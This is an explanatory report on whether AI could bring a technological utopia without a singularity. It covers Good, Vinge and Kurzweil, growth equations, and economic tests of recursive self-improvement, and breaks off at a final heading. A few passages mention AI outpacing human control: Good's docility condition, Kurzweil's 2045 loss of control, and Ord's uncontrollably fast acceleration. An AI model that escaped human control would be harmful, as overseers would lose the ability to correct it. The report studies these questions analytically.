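# Technological utopia without a singularity, and how AI-driven change differs from one

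## What "the singularity" and "technological utopia" mean

The technological singularity is the hypothesis that machine intelligence will surpass human intelligence and then drive change too fast for anyone to predict or control. A technological utopia is a society that technology has made far better than today's. People often link the two because the best-known advocates of the singularity have promised utopia as its result. But a singularity could end in disaster, and a society could in principle become rich, healthy and free of drudgery with the help of machines that stayed under human control. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists at least nine senses in which writers have used the word "singularity", which makes it hard to ask clearly whether artificial intelligence (AI) could do that much good without one.

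### From von Neumann to Good

The idea that technical progress might accelerate without limit predates the computer. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams based a general "Law of Acceleration" on the rate at which coal output doubled, and he later extended it to human thought. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that Adams expected the line of progress to point straight to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

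The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function breaks down, as 1/x does at zero. *John von Neumann* (1958) is Stanislaw Ulam's memoir of his friend, who helped found game theory and computer design and died in 1957. It recalls a conversation about how technology and ways of life were changing ever faster, so that humanity seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The wording is Ulam's paraphrase. Von Neumann never wrote about the idea, according to *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025). Later writers who credit the idea to von Neumann are therefore relying on one remembered conversation, and Ulam's sentence about it doesn't mention thinking machines.

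The machines came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. Good wrote in 1951 that a machine would probably cross from intellectual inferior to intellectual superior once it could do its own programming. In an essay of 1962 he expected a computer able to design a better computer by 1978, at a cost of $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. His best-known statement followed three years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, started from the claim that human survival depends on building an "ultraintelligent machine" early. The core of the argument fits into four steps:

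1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, far better than the cleverest human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human could. If humans designed it, it could design a machine better than itself.
4. The same reasoning applies to the next machine, and the next. If each does what it is able to do, an "intelligence explosion" follows and human intelligence falls far behind.

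The philosopher David Chalmers added the second half of step 3. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) also restates the whole argument as three premises, so that an opponent can see exactly what to deny. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after. The third is that superintelligence will follow soon after that, meaning AI at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", which Chalmers limits to disasters, a lack of motivation to build such systems, and active prevention. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that intelligence is a single quantity that can be measured and compared across systems, which a critic could reject.

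This reasoning doesn't specify how quickly machines would improve or how large each improvement would be. Chalmers allows centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others, and the conclusion would still be true if every generation of machines took twenty years. If each improvement is half the size of the previous one, the improvements never stop, but their total levels off. The philosopher David Thorstad focuses on this weakness in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), arguing that the hypothesis needs scientifically implausible growth assumptions. Good's four steps make an explosion conceivable, but its likelihood depends on how hard each further improvement is.

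Good called the ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Many people who quote the line omit his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

### Vinge and Kurzweil

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, named the singularity in a 1983 magazine article and gave the idea its standard form in an essay for a NASA symposium ten years later. In that essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways this could happen, not all of them through AI: computers that "wake up", networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

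Vinge argues by analogy for a break in history. Animals adapt to problems about as fast as natural selection works, because the trials have to happen in the world itself. Humans can run trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials much faster again would differ from humans as much as humans differ from other animals, and they could work on making still better minds. Vinge called the result a singularity because, once it comes, "our models must be discarded" and the world runs by different rules.

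Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, explained that some regularity fails at a singularity, but nothing has to become infinite. He distinguished a "soft takeoff", which takes years and whose beginning and end people might dispute, from a "hard takeoff", which might take less than 100 hours and arrive without obvious warning. He saw many reasons for hope in a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one.

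In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that von Neumann seemed to be thinking only of ordinary progress, whereas for him "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he wrote, the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He also imagined a future in which the singularity never came. Hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. Very powerful machines would exist, but none would wake up. Vinge thought people would probably see this as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress. He borrowed the picture from Gunther Stent, who published *The Coming of the Golden Age* in 1969.

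Vinge's essay, which made the singularity famous, already contained a kind of technological utopia without one, but he thought little of it. He compared two futures, one in which technological progress accelerates sharply and one in which it levels off. He left out a third, in which technology keeps improving at a pace people can follow, though he returned to the no-singularity case in a 2007 talk.

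Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who worked on early speech and text recognition, predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that the singularity would come around 2045. He also predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. He based both dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, his claim that each generation of technology helps to build the next, so progress in information technology is exponential.

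Kurzweil derived the second date from simple arithmetic, which the research group AI Impacts has reconstructed in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. He estimated the combined capacity of all living human brains at about 10²⁶ computations per second. He expected that in the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ computations per second and the world would spend about $10¹² a year on computing. That spending equals 10⁹ purchases of $1,000, which would add 10²⁶ computations per second each year, as much as all human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ computations per second, and a year's production would exceed the capacity of all human brains by a factor of a billion. Kurzweil considered only the second milestone large enough to count as a singularity.

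AI Impacts found no clear reason for setting the threshold at a billion times humanity's output. If a year's output equal to all of humanity would transform the world, the date should be earlier, and if it would not, it is hard to say why a billion times as much is the right threshold. The calculation also measures hardware, and Kurzweil's belief that the software would arrive in time depended on a separate forecast that understanding of the brain was growing exponentially too. The year 2045 is best read as the point where one extrapolated price curve reaches a threshold that Kurzweil chose.

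Kurzweil told the radio programme Science Friday, in an interview about the sequel to his 2005 book, "I'm sticking with that prediction." But his meaning of "singularity" has moved further from Vinge's. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, published in 2024, he defines it as the event in which humans merge with AI by joining their brains to computers, and calls the term a metaphor for a change too radical for our present minds to comprehend. He writes that rates of change will not become infinite and that people will enhance their own thinking fast enough to adapt. Yet in BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, an interview about the same book, he attaches a very different prospect to the same date, describing 2045 as the time when "we no longer have control of AI".

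### Three schools that disagree

By 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and its dangers, had tired of this sort of mixture. In a short essay, he sorted advocates of the singularity into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim (Yudkowsky, 2007).

Kurzweil belongs to the school of accelerating change. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up because each advance helps produce the next, so people underestimate future change when they expect about as much as they saw in their own past. The strong form of the claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so a careful forecaster can predict roughly when a given technology will arrive.

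Vinge's event horizon school is named after the boundary of a black hole, past which an outside observer can see nothing. Its core argument is that human brains have produced all progress so far, so a world with smarter minds will differ in kind from anything before. Its strong claim is that nobody can foresee what a superhuman mind will do without being equally intelligent, so the future becomes completely unpredictable once such minds appear.

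The third school is named after Good's intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky counts himself a member. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so if technology can in turn produce greater intelligence, each gain helps bring about the next. In the strong version, this process resembles a nuclear chain reaction, which runs away when each fission sets off more than one other on average. Yudkowsky expects that each improvement in intelligence will likewise set off more than one further improvement of similar size, until superintelligence arrives.

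The three core claims support one another, and a person could hold all of them, but the strong claims conflict. A chart that extends the price of computing to 2099, well past the arrival of superhuman AI, shows how. If the strong event horizon claim is right, the chart is worthless beyond that arrival, because minds that no forecaster can predict will be deciding what happens. If the strong explosion claim is right, progress will be far faster than the chart shows once machines that think at the speed of transistors are doing the research. A forecaster who dates the singularity from a smooth curve and then describes daily life in the decades after it is combining two schools that cannot both be right, since an event horizon rules out the prediction that smooth curves allow.

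The event horizon claim in its strong form also goes too far. Superhuman minds would make many details unforeseeable, but it does not follow that we could predict nothing about their world. Yudkowsky illustrates the claim with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, arguing that you must play at its level to know where it will move. But a weak player who cannot guess a single move can still predict with great confidence who will win. A contributor to an online debate of Vinge's ideas, collected in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, made a similar point that ants might correctly predict a few simple things about much cleverer creatures.

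Chalmers instead distinguished three senses of "singularity". In the loose sense, ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. The core sense, between these two, is Good's intelligence explosion. The loose sense is broad enough to cover events already under way, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has applied it to them.

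### Four claims in one word

These schools draw on four separate claims: that machines will become more intelligent than humans, that each improvement will help produce the next, that change will be extremely fast, and that nobody will be able to predict it. Someone who says "the singularity is coming" usually means all four, but any one of them could be true while the others are false.

Machines could surpass human intelligence without runaway growth. Sandberg describes a "linear singularity" in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence grows linearly, as a + bt, where t is time. Suppose humans stand at 100, and machines start at 10 and gain 3 points a year. The machines draw level in year 30 and reach 190 in year 60, with no feedback or acceleration, and anyone who knew the starting levels and the growth rate could have calculated the crossover date in advance.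 Sandberg adds that this steady progress might still feel like an explosion, because people are poor at distinguishing levels of intelligence below the human level but good at noticing differences near their own. They would see little change for decades and then what looked like a sudden leap.

Self-feeding improvement has been going on since prehistory. Pottery furnaces made it possible to smelt metal, metal made better tools, and those tools helped make even better ones. This chain, one of Kurzweil's own examples, involved no superhuman mind, and its steps took thousands of years. Chip-makers have used computers to design the next computers for decades, at a pace so regular that the industry planned around it. Recursive self-improvement in AI means that AI helps make better AI, whether or not humans take part and whether or not progress speeds up. An intelligence explosion is the runaway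 case, in which each step comes faster or is larger than the last.

A mind can be extremely fast without being more intelligent. Vinge called a mind that thinks like a human but much faster "weak superhumanity", and he doubted that a thousand years of thinking by a sped-up dog would produce one human insight. If a program had the abilities of a good human researcher, ran a thousand times faster than a person and never worked on AI, it would finish a century of desk research in about five weeks. Human researchers would have reached the same sort of results anyway, and people could check them step by step.

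The popular picture of a singularity owes much to a different kind of speed, in which faster computers hasten the design of still faster ones. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and traces the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose human-level AI systems design computer chips, and that it takes them two years of work, as they experience it, to double the speed of the chips they run on. The first doubling takes two calendar years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, the calculation reaches infinitely many doublings after four years, though physical limits would stop the process long before then. The designers in this example become faster without becoming more intelligent, so Chalmers treats the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as logically independent.

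Unpredictable change is common in history. No one in the 1450s could have predicted what the printing press would do to European religion and science. The press had no intelligence, could not improve itself, and took generations to have its full effect. One of the nine meanings on Sandberg's list, a "complexity disaster", could also happen without advanced AI. In this scenario, an increasingly interconnected world becomes unstable and enters a crisis whose outcome nobody can predict.

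The four claims are connected in practice. Very fast change is harder to predict, and a superhuman machine would be well placed to improve its successors. But these are only tendencies, so each claim needs its own evidence. A company that reports AI doing much of its AI research has given evidence for the second claim, but not yet for the other three.

### Transformative AI

Another term, "transformative AI", means AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition doesn't specify how the AI works, who improves it or how long the change takes.

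The agricultural revolution spread over thousands of years, and the industrial revolution took several generations to remake the countries where it began, and longer elsewhere. Both changed how nearly everyone lived, what they ate and how many people there were, and humans did the inventing in both. AI could bring as much change even if human engineers designed every new version and hospitals, schools and factories took fifty years to adopt it. A singularity would almost certainly be transformative, but AI could be transformative without one.

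The term also doesn't imply that the change will be good or bad. Fisher and Severini treat whether advanced AI will transform society as a question that comes before whether the change will help or harm, and they complain that public debate skips to the second question. In their account, people still confuse the ideas because experts who expect AI to transform society share many assumptions with the singularity movement of the 1980s and 1990s, above all that technological progress has a long-run direction and keeps accelerating. Some of these experts kept the assumptions after dropping the movement's vocabulary. The beliefs share an origin, but someone can reject all of Kurzweil's growth curves and still expect AI to matter as much as steam power did.

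### Technological utopia

Thomas More coined "utopia" for his 1516 book as a pun on Greek words that can mean either "no place" or "good place". The philosopher Martin Sand surveys how scholars have since defined it in *Technological Utopianism and the Idea of Justice* (2024). For the sociologist Krishan Kumar, a utopia is a state of impossible perfection that is somehow still within human reach, and describing it serves to criticise the society of the day. The historian Howard Segal requires a radical improvement that reaches into the basic structure of society. The sociologist Ruth Levitas requires only the desire for a better way of living and being.

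Sand suggests that technological utopia could be roughly defined as Kumar's perfect state, brought about more by technology than by social reform. He thinks this would satisfy most scholars, but he sympathizes with Levitas, since a narrow definition would exclude visions that almost everyone calls utopian. Perfection is also a poor test because no society could meet it, with or without a singularity, so it can't help us compare the two. A more useful definition of a technological utopia is a society far better than today's, largely because of technology.

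Sand sees utopian visions as valuable because they lead us to question assumptions. Theories of justice usually assume that goods are scarce, that people die and that human beings are only somewhat altruistic. Utopian writers ask whether these things must stay true, and the answer may differ for each. Ending scarcity and ending death are very different tasks, and "far better" could refer to either. This report uses three working standards to distinguish such goals, and the standards don't come from any single author.

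1. The end of severe deprivation: nobody goes hungry, lives in extreme poverty or dies of a disease that medicine knows how to treat.
2. General abundance, with long healthy lives and little compulsory work.
3. A posthuman condition, such as an end to ageing, or minds that run on computers.

The first standard depends heavily on getting food, money and medicine to people who lack them, while the third depends on scientific knowledge that nobody has yet. An AI well short of superintelligence might be enough for the first and useless for the third, so whether utopia is possible without a singularity may depend on which standard is used.

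Advocates of the singularity have tended to claim that it would meet all three standards. Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the possible benefits of an intelligence explosion, though he does not argue that only an explosion could bring them. Kurzweil expects one of the most extravagant items under the third standard to arrive before the singularity. This is "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year of healthy life for every year that passes, and Gefen (2026), in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, reports his date for it as 2032, thirteen years before his date for the singularity. The 2032 date deserves little trust, because Gefen found scientists intrigued but far from convinced, and Becker notes that in 2009 Kurzweil expected the technology of 2024 to restore him to a biological age of forty, which seems not to have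 happened.

Vinge tied at least part of the third standard to superhuman minds because he thought a mind that never grows could not really live forever. He argued that after a few thousand years it would only repeat itself, like a loop of tape, so a person who wanted to live indefinitely would have to become something greater than human. If he was right, endless life inherently requires superhuman intelligence, but a healthy life of two or three hundred years does not.

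## How to tell a singularity from fast technological change

Two of the four claims that people combine under the word "singularity" are that each improvement helps produce the next and that change becomes extremely fast. Researchers can check both of these claims about growth against data, such as how quickly AI models improve, how long a company takes to build each new one, or a country's productivity. But a runaway process and a merely fast one look almost the same at the start.

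### Growth below, at and above the exponential

Much of the mathematical work starts from one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the level of some technology, such as AI capability, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. The constant k sets the general pace. The exponent r sets how much the current level helps further progress.

If r = 1, doubling A exactly doubles the speed of improvement. A then grows by the same percentage every year, like money earning compound interest at a fixed rate. This is exponential growth. If r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed, so A keeps rising but by a smaller percentage each year. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed, so the percentage rises as A grows, and A approaches infinity at a finite date. This is hyperbolic growth, and mathematicians call that date a singularity.

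Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year, so that growth begins at 10% a year whatever the value of r.

| Year | A if r = 0.5 | A if r = 1 | A if r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

With r = 1.5, the first doubling takes 5.9 years, the second 4.1, the third 2.9 and the fourth 2.1. Each takes about 71% as long as the one before, so the infinite series of doublings adds up to 20 years. Yet the hyperbolic curve is only 1% above the exponential one after two years and 8% above it after five, and nobody can measure AI capability that finely. Someone who waited until year 10 would see capability at 4 times its starting level instead of 2.7 times, but could still attribute the difference to a slightly higher k.

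A good fit to past data doesn't settle whether a trend will end in a singularity either. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to nearly 2,000 years of world population estimates and published the date at which it reached infinity: Friday, 13 November 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. The paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. But the curve described a real pattern, because for most of history larger populations had grown faster. Then, within about a decade of the forecast, population growth peaked and began to slow as people had fewer children. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) remarks that hyperbolic growth has now returned as a hypothesis about software.

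Few people who use such equations for AI expect anything to become infinite. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone in the field does. Most expect the equation to stop holding before the date when its value becomes infinite, but they disagree about how capable AI will be by then.

### Where an exponent above 1 could come from

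In most industries r is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find. The economist Charles Jones put this into a standard model in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The number β is positive because people tend to find the easy ideas first. With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is less than 1, so progress slows.

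Ord shows what happens when AI systems do the research instead. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software. On a fixed stock of computers, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that can run, so L rises in proportion to A. The exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, the exponent is 1.3 and growth is hyperbolic. If β is 0.9, the exponent is 0.9 and the growth rate falls over time, even though machines do all the research.

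So even if research is fully automated, which Good expected to set off an explosion, progress could still fizzle. The calculation also leaves out intelligence. It describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, but a very large number of mediocre researchers might not be able to do what a brilliant one can.

### Why the feedback loop has to shrink

Economists who use the power-law equation often treat any growth faster than exponential as hyperbolic. Ord shows that this is a side effect of the equation they chose. Suppose that the speed of improvement is some function f(A) of the current level, without assuming a power law. The time needed to gain a small amount dA is then dA/f(A). Adding up these small times all the way to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

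t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

If the total is finite, there is a singularity, provided that f(A) never falls to zero as A grows. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. The total is finite for f(A) = A² but infinite for f(A) = A, which is why exponential growth never approaches a vertical line, or asymptote, as a hyperbola does.

The function f(A) = A log A lies between these. A then grows faster than any exponential but still has a finite value on every date. Its logarithm grows exponentially, so A might go from 10 to 100 in one year, to 10,000 in the next and to 100 million in the third. Ord thinks this could happen if each researcher became slightly more productive as the research community grew. He also found that even Kurzweil preferred this form in 2003, because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

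The A log A case matters more when feedback takes time, as it always does in practice. An AI system must help design a successor, and engineers must train and deploy that successor before it can help design the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it never falls below one month, there are at most twelve cycles in a year. Each multiplies A by a finite number, so A is still finite at the end of the year, however large the gains. A singularity requires infinitely many cycles in a finite time, which is possible only if the cycles keep getting shorter.

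Generation times also have to shrink fast enough that their total is finite. In Solomonoff's speed explosion, each generation takes half as long as the one before, so the total is finite. Generations of 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on have no finite total, although each is shorter than the last. Ord calls this requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps. The only other requirement is that the gains add up without limit. Small, shrinking gains can do that, so even trivial improvements can produce a singularity if generation times shrink quickly enough. If the times shrink too slowly, even enormous improvements in each generation won't produce one.

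The speed explosion meets the Zeno condition by assumption. Ord estimates that some real feedback loops take decades, such as developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. Finding better ways to train a model takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but that affects only a small part of what makes it good at research, and the gains would probably run out quickly. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero.

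Ord therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would pass through phases. Progress would start out exponential, at the speed of human research. As AI took over and the loops shortened, the growth rate would rise, making progress faster than exponential. Once the loops could get no shorter, growth would become exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, it would level off as AI approached some limit.

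An observer in the second phase could easily mistake it for the approach to a singularity. Ord gives the example of a measure of AI that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continued, the measure would rise about 300-fold in a year, still with no asymptote. A process could fail the mathematical test for a singularity and still be too fast to control. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else about the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress. Vinge's idea of a singularity did not require anything to become infinite either.

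### Reading the exponent from data

In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) propose continuously estimating r from recent progress to see whether it is above 1. An operator would log the level of capability and its rate of improvement, plot one against the other on logarithmic scales and watch the slope. The proposal also includes physical ceilings, since a data centre's power supply and cooling limit how fast anything inside it can improve.

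Ord's results suggest that the slope can be a warning sign of a singularity but not proof of one. Whether A reaches infinity depends on f(A) over its entire range, and no one can observe f(A) at levels of A that haven't been reached yet. An exponent of 1.5 today may drop below 1 once the easy gains are gone, and an exponent of 0.9 may rise as AI takes over more of the work.

The exponent r also depends on the choice of scale. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, which ranks players by their results. But Elo is logarithmic, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. This makes r 0 when progress is measured in Elo and 1 when it is measured in odds. Jafari and colleagues hold that rescaling individual scores does not change their estimate, but the chess example counts against that.

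Some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. One popular measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if the AI system completes tasks of that length with a 50% success rate. A system that never failed at the kinds of task tested would have an infinite time horizon, but it could still be bad at learning new skills or at other kinds of work.

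### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask about the strength of the feedback today and set aside the shape of the curve in the far future. These nine economists start by separating four things that discussions of AI often run together:

- **A feedback loop** exists when a system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow. Most technologies have one, and AI has had one for a long time.
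- **Automatability** of research means that AI can make technical improvements at least as well as human researchers, at the same cost. Companies might still employ people, because of regulation or slow adoption.
- **Self-sustaining acceleration** means that AI is enough to keep progress speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.
- **An intelligence explosion** means that capabilities go to infinity in finite time. This is narrower than Good's sense, which doesn't require infinity.

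Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the next. A company whose AI writes most of its code has a feedback loop, but it may not be close to automatability, and its progress may be accelerating only because it keeps buying more computers. Two of the economists, in a 2026 note for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because some people use it for any feedback at all, others only for growth faster than exponential, and others only for full autonomy.

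Their own test uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed. If 1% more capable AI leads to 0.3% faster discovery of new algorithms, the elasticity is 0.3. Elasticities multiply along a chain of causes, and the products from separate chains add together.

In the simplest version, today's algorithms affect tomorrow's improvements in two ways. Existing knowledge makes new ideas easier or harder to find, and better algorithms make AI more capable, which helps it find still better algorithms. Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms directly speeds up discovery by 0.4% and also makes AI 2% more capable, and each 1% of capability speeds up discovery by 0.2%. The total elasticity is 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.8. Because that is below 1, each round of progress yields a smaller proportional gain than the last unless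 people add more researchers or computers. If each 1% of capability sped up discovery by 0.4%, the total would be 1.2 and progress would accelerate by itself. This threshold is the same as r = 1, but the economists have split the exponent into parts that someone could measure.

Cunningham and colleagues rearranged the condition as a product of three factors, which must exceed 1, so that they could put real numbers in. The first factor is the return to research, or how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. Both seemed to be tripling every year, so they set this factor at 1. The second is how much capability rises as algorithms improve, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks. They estimated it at 6.5 from past trends, which means that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. The third is how much research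 effort rises with each point on the index. Nobody has measured this directly, but it would have to be at least 15% to meet the condition, since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1.

They then made a rough estimate of the missing number. In an early 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that the company's AI made them about four times as productive. Studies had found no clear benefit in February 2025. The index rose by 16 points between a model from that month and a recent one. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is roughly 4.

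At 9%, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 points and so raises research effort by a little under 50%. With a return to research of 1, efficiency then rises by a little under 50%, well short of the doubling that started the round. On these figures, AI is speeding up AI research but could not sustain an acceleration alone.

The result is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would give only about 4% per point. But 9% is an average over more than a year in which the benefit was growing, so the current figure could be higher. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 study that covered only pretraining, the first main stage of building a model. They list other estimates, from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If everything else stays the same, the tenfold figure lowers the threshold to about 7%, below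 the 9% estimate, while the 1.5-fold figure raises it above 40%. The calibration also leaves out money, although AI companies already spend their growing revenue on more chips. In the METR note, the two economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A later estimate also depends mostly on this unknown. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) separates how many research tasks AI can do from how much work it gets out of each computer on those tasks. Both have to improve quickly for acceleration to sustain itself. If AI becomes more efficient but learns no new tasks, the humans doing the remaining tasks limit the pace of research. If it learns new tasks but becomes no more efficient, a fixed stock of computers has to cover more and more work. Tadepalli scores each factor so that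 anything above 1 is fast enough, and estimates 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. The plausible range for efficiency is 0.45 to 2.52. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of simulations that vary all the inputs.

Tadepalli's 49% is consistent with the shortfall that Cunningham and colleagues found, because they ask whether the loop is strong enough now, while he asks whether it would become strong enough if recent trends continued. He also leaves out possible shortages of computing power for training and experiments. Both calculations depend heavily on how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient, which the AI companies could measure far better than outsiders can.

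### When AI research accelerates and the economy doesn't

Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI need not reach the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which produce value elsewhere. Only the narrow capabilities have to feed back into AI development for the acceleration to sustain itself. An AI system could become superb at making AI training cheaper, and use that skill to become better still, while barely improving at running a clinic or managing a building site.

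This could happen because computers learn fastest where they can check the answer. An AI system can measure how fast a program runs, so it can try thousands of variants and keep the best. It is harder to score how well a hospital has organised its wards, and the data may not exist. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They imagine AI solving long-standing mathematical puzzles while progress in messier fields remains slow. They also allow that a narrow system might discover a general method, such as a way to learn from very few examples, that would quickly improve everything else.

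An acceleration can also stall within AI research itself. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total computing power needed from 100 units to 55. Even infinite efficiency would reduce it only to 50, and further gains would require improving the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. A spurt could pass the elasticity test while it lasted, which is another reason to distrust a single reading above 1.

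### Nordhaus's economic tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for a singularity in national statistics several years before the release of ChatGPT. He drafted *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* in 2015, revised it in 2017, and published the final version in a journal in 2021. He defined a singularity as a sharp acceleration in economic growth caused by information technology, and dated it to the point at which growth passes 20% a year.

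Computing had become cheaper by about 53% a year since 1940, and Nordhaus asked why this had not transformed the growth of the whole economy. He answered that "the economy does not run on bits alone". People need food and housing, and production needs labour, energy and materials. If firms can easily substitute computing for scarcer inputs, computing takes over a growing part of production and the economy begins to grow like the computer industry. If they can't, the scarce inputs limit growth, and further improvements in computing eventually stop mattering.

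Economists measure how easily inputs replace one another with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when substitution is easy. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed workforce, capital that improved by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth changed little for decades, but after about 70 years it became extremely fast. Wages also soared, even though nearly all income went to the owners of capital, because total income had grown so much.

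He checked consumers first. Across 89 categories of American spending since 1929, the goods whose prices fell fastest had tended to take a slightly smaller share of budgets. This slowed overall growth by perhaps 0.1% a year. He then applied six tests to production, also with American data:

1. **Substitution between capital and labour.** A singularity requires an elasticity above 1. The evidence put it near 1, too close to call.
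2. **Productivity growth.** It should be rising. It had peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014.
3. **Capital's share of income.** It should rise towards 100%. It had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that pace it would reach 80%, the level at which growth passed 20% in his simulation, around 2100, give or take twenty years.
4. **Capital compared with output.** The stock of capital, adjusted for quality, should grow ever faster than output. The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960.
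5. **Information capital.** Computers, software and similar assets should make up a growing share of all capital. They did, but would take more than a century to dominate.
6. **Hidden productivity.** If official figures missed the benefits of information technology, industries that use it should show unexplained gains. Nordhaus found no broad gains of this kind through 2014.

Two tests were weakly positive and four were negative or unclear, so Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. This conclusion describes the American economy up to about 2015 well, but it is much weaker as a forecast. He admitted that his straight-line projection of capital's share was primitive, and it leaves out the acceleration he was looking for. His simulated economy would have failed several of the tests for decades before its growth accelerated. The tests also respond late, because a new technology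 shows up in productivity only after firms have adopted it, and an acceleration confined to AI companies might not show up at all.

Nordhaus's tests also don't separate the kinds of growth that Ord distinguishes. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) points out that Nordhaus did not distinguish growth that reaches infinity at a finite date from growth that never does. By his definition, an economy growing at a constant 25% a year would count as a singularity, though its growth would be merely exponential. His tests are best at detecting whether AI is transforming the economy, whatever the cause, while the generation time and the total elasticity bear more directly on whether AI is driving its own improvement.

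| Test | What a singularity would show | What rapid but ordinary change would show |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of AI capability with outside inputs held fixed | The growth rate keeps rising as capability rises | The growth rate holds steady or falls |
| Generation time | Each trip round the loop is shorter, heading for zero in the strict mathematical case | Trips shorten for a while, then reach a floor |
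| Total elasticity of the feedback | Above 1 across a wide range of capability | Below 1, or above 1 only during a spurt |
| Narrow and broad capabilities | Gains in AI research carry over to most kinds of work | Gains stay mostly in tasks that computers can check |
| Productivity growth | Rises year after year without settling | Rises, then settles at a new rate |
| Capital's share of income | Climbs towards 100% | Changes slowly or levels off |

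## The case that gradual AI progress is enough

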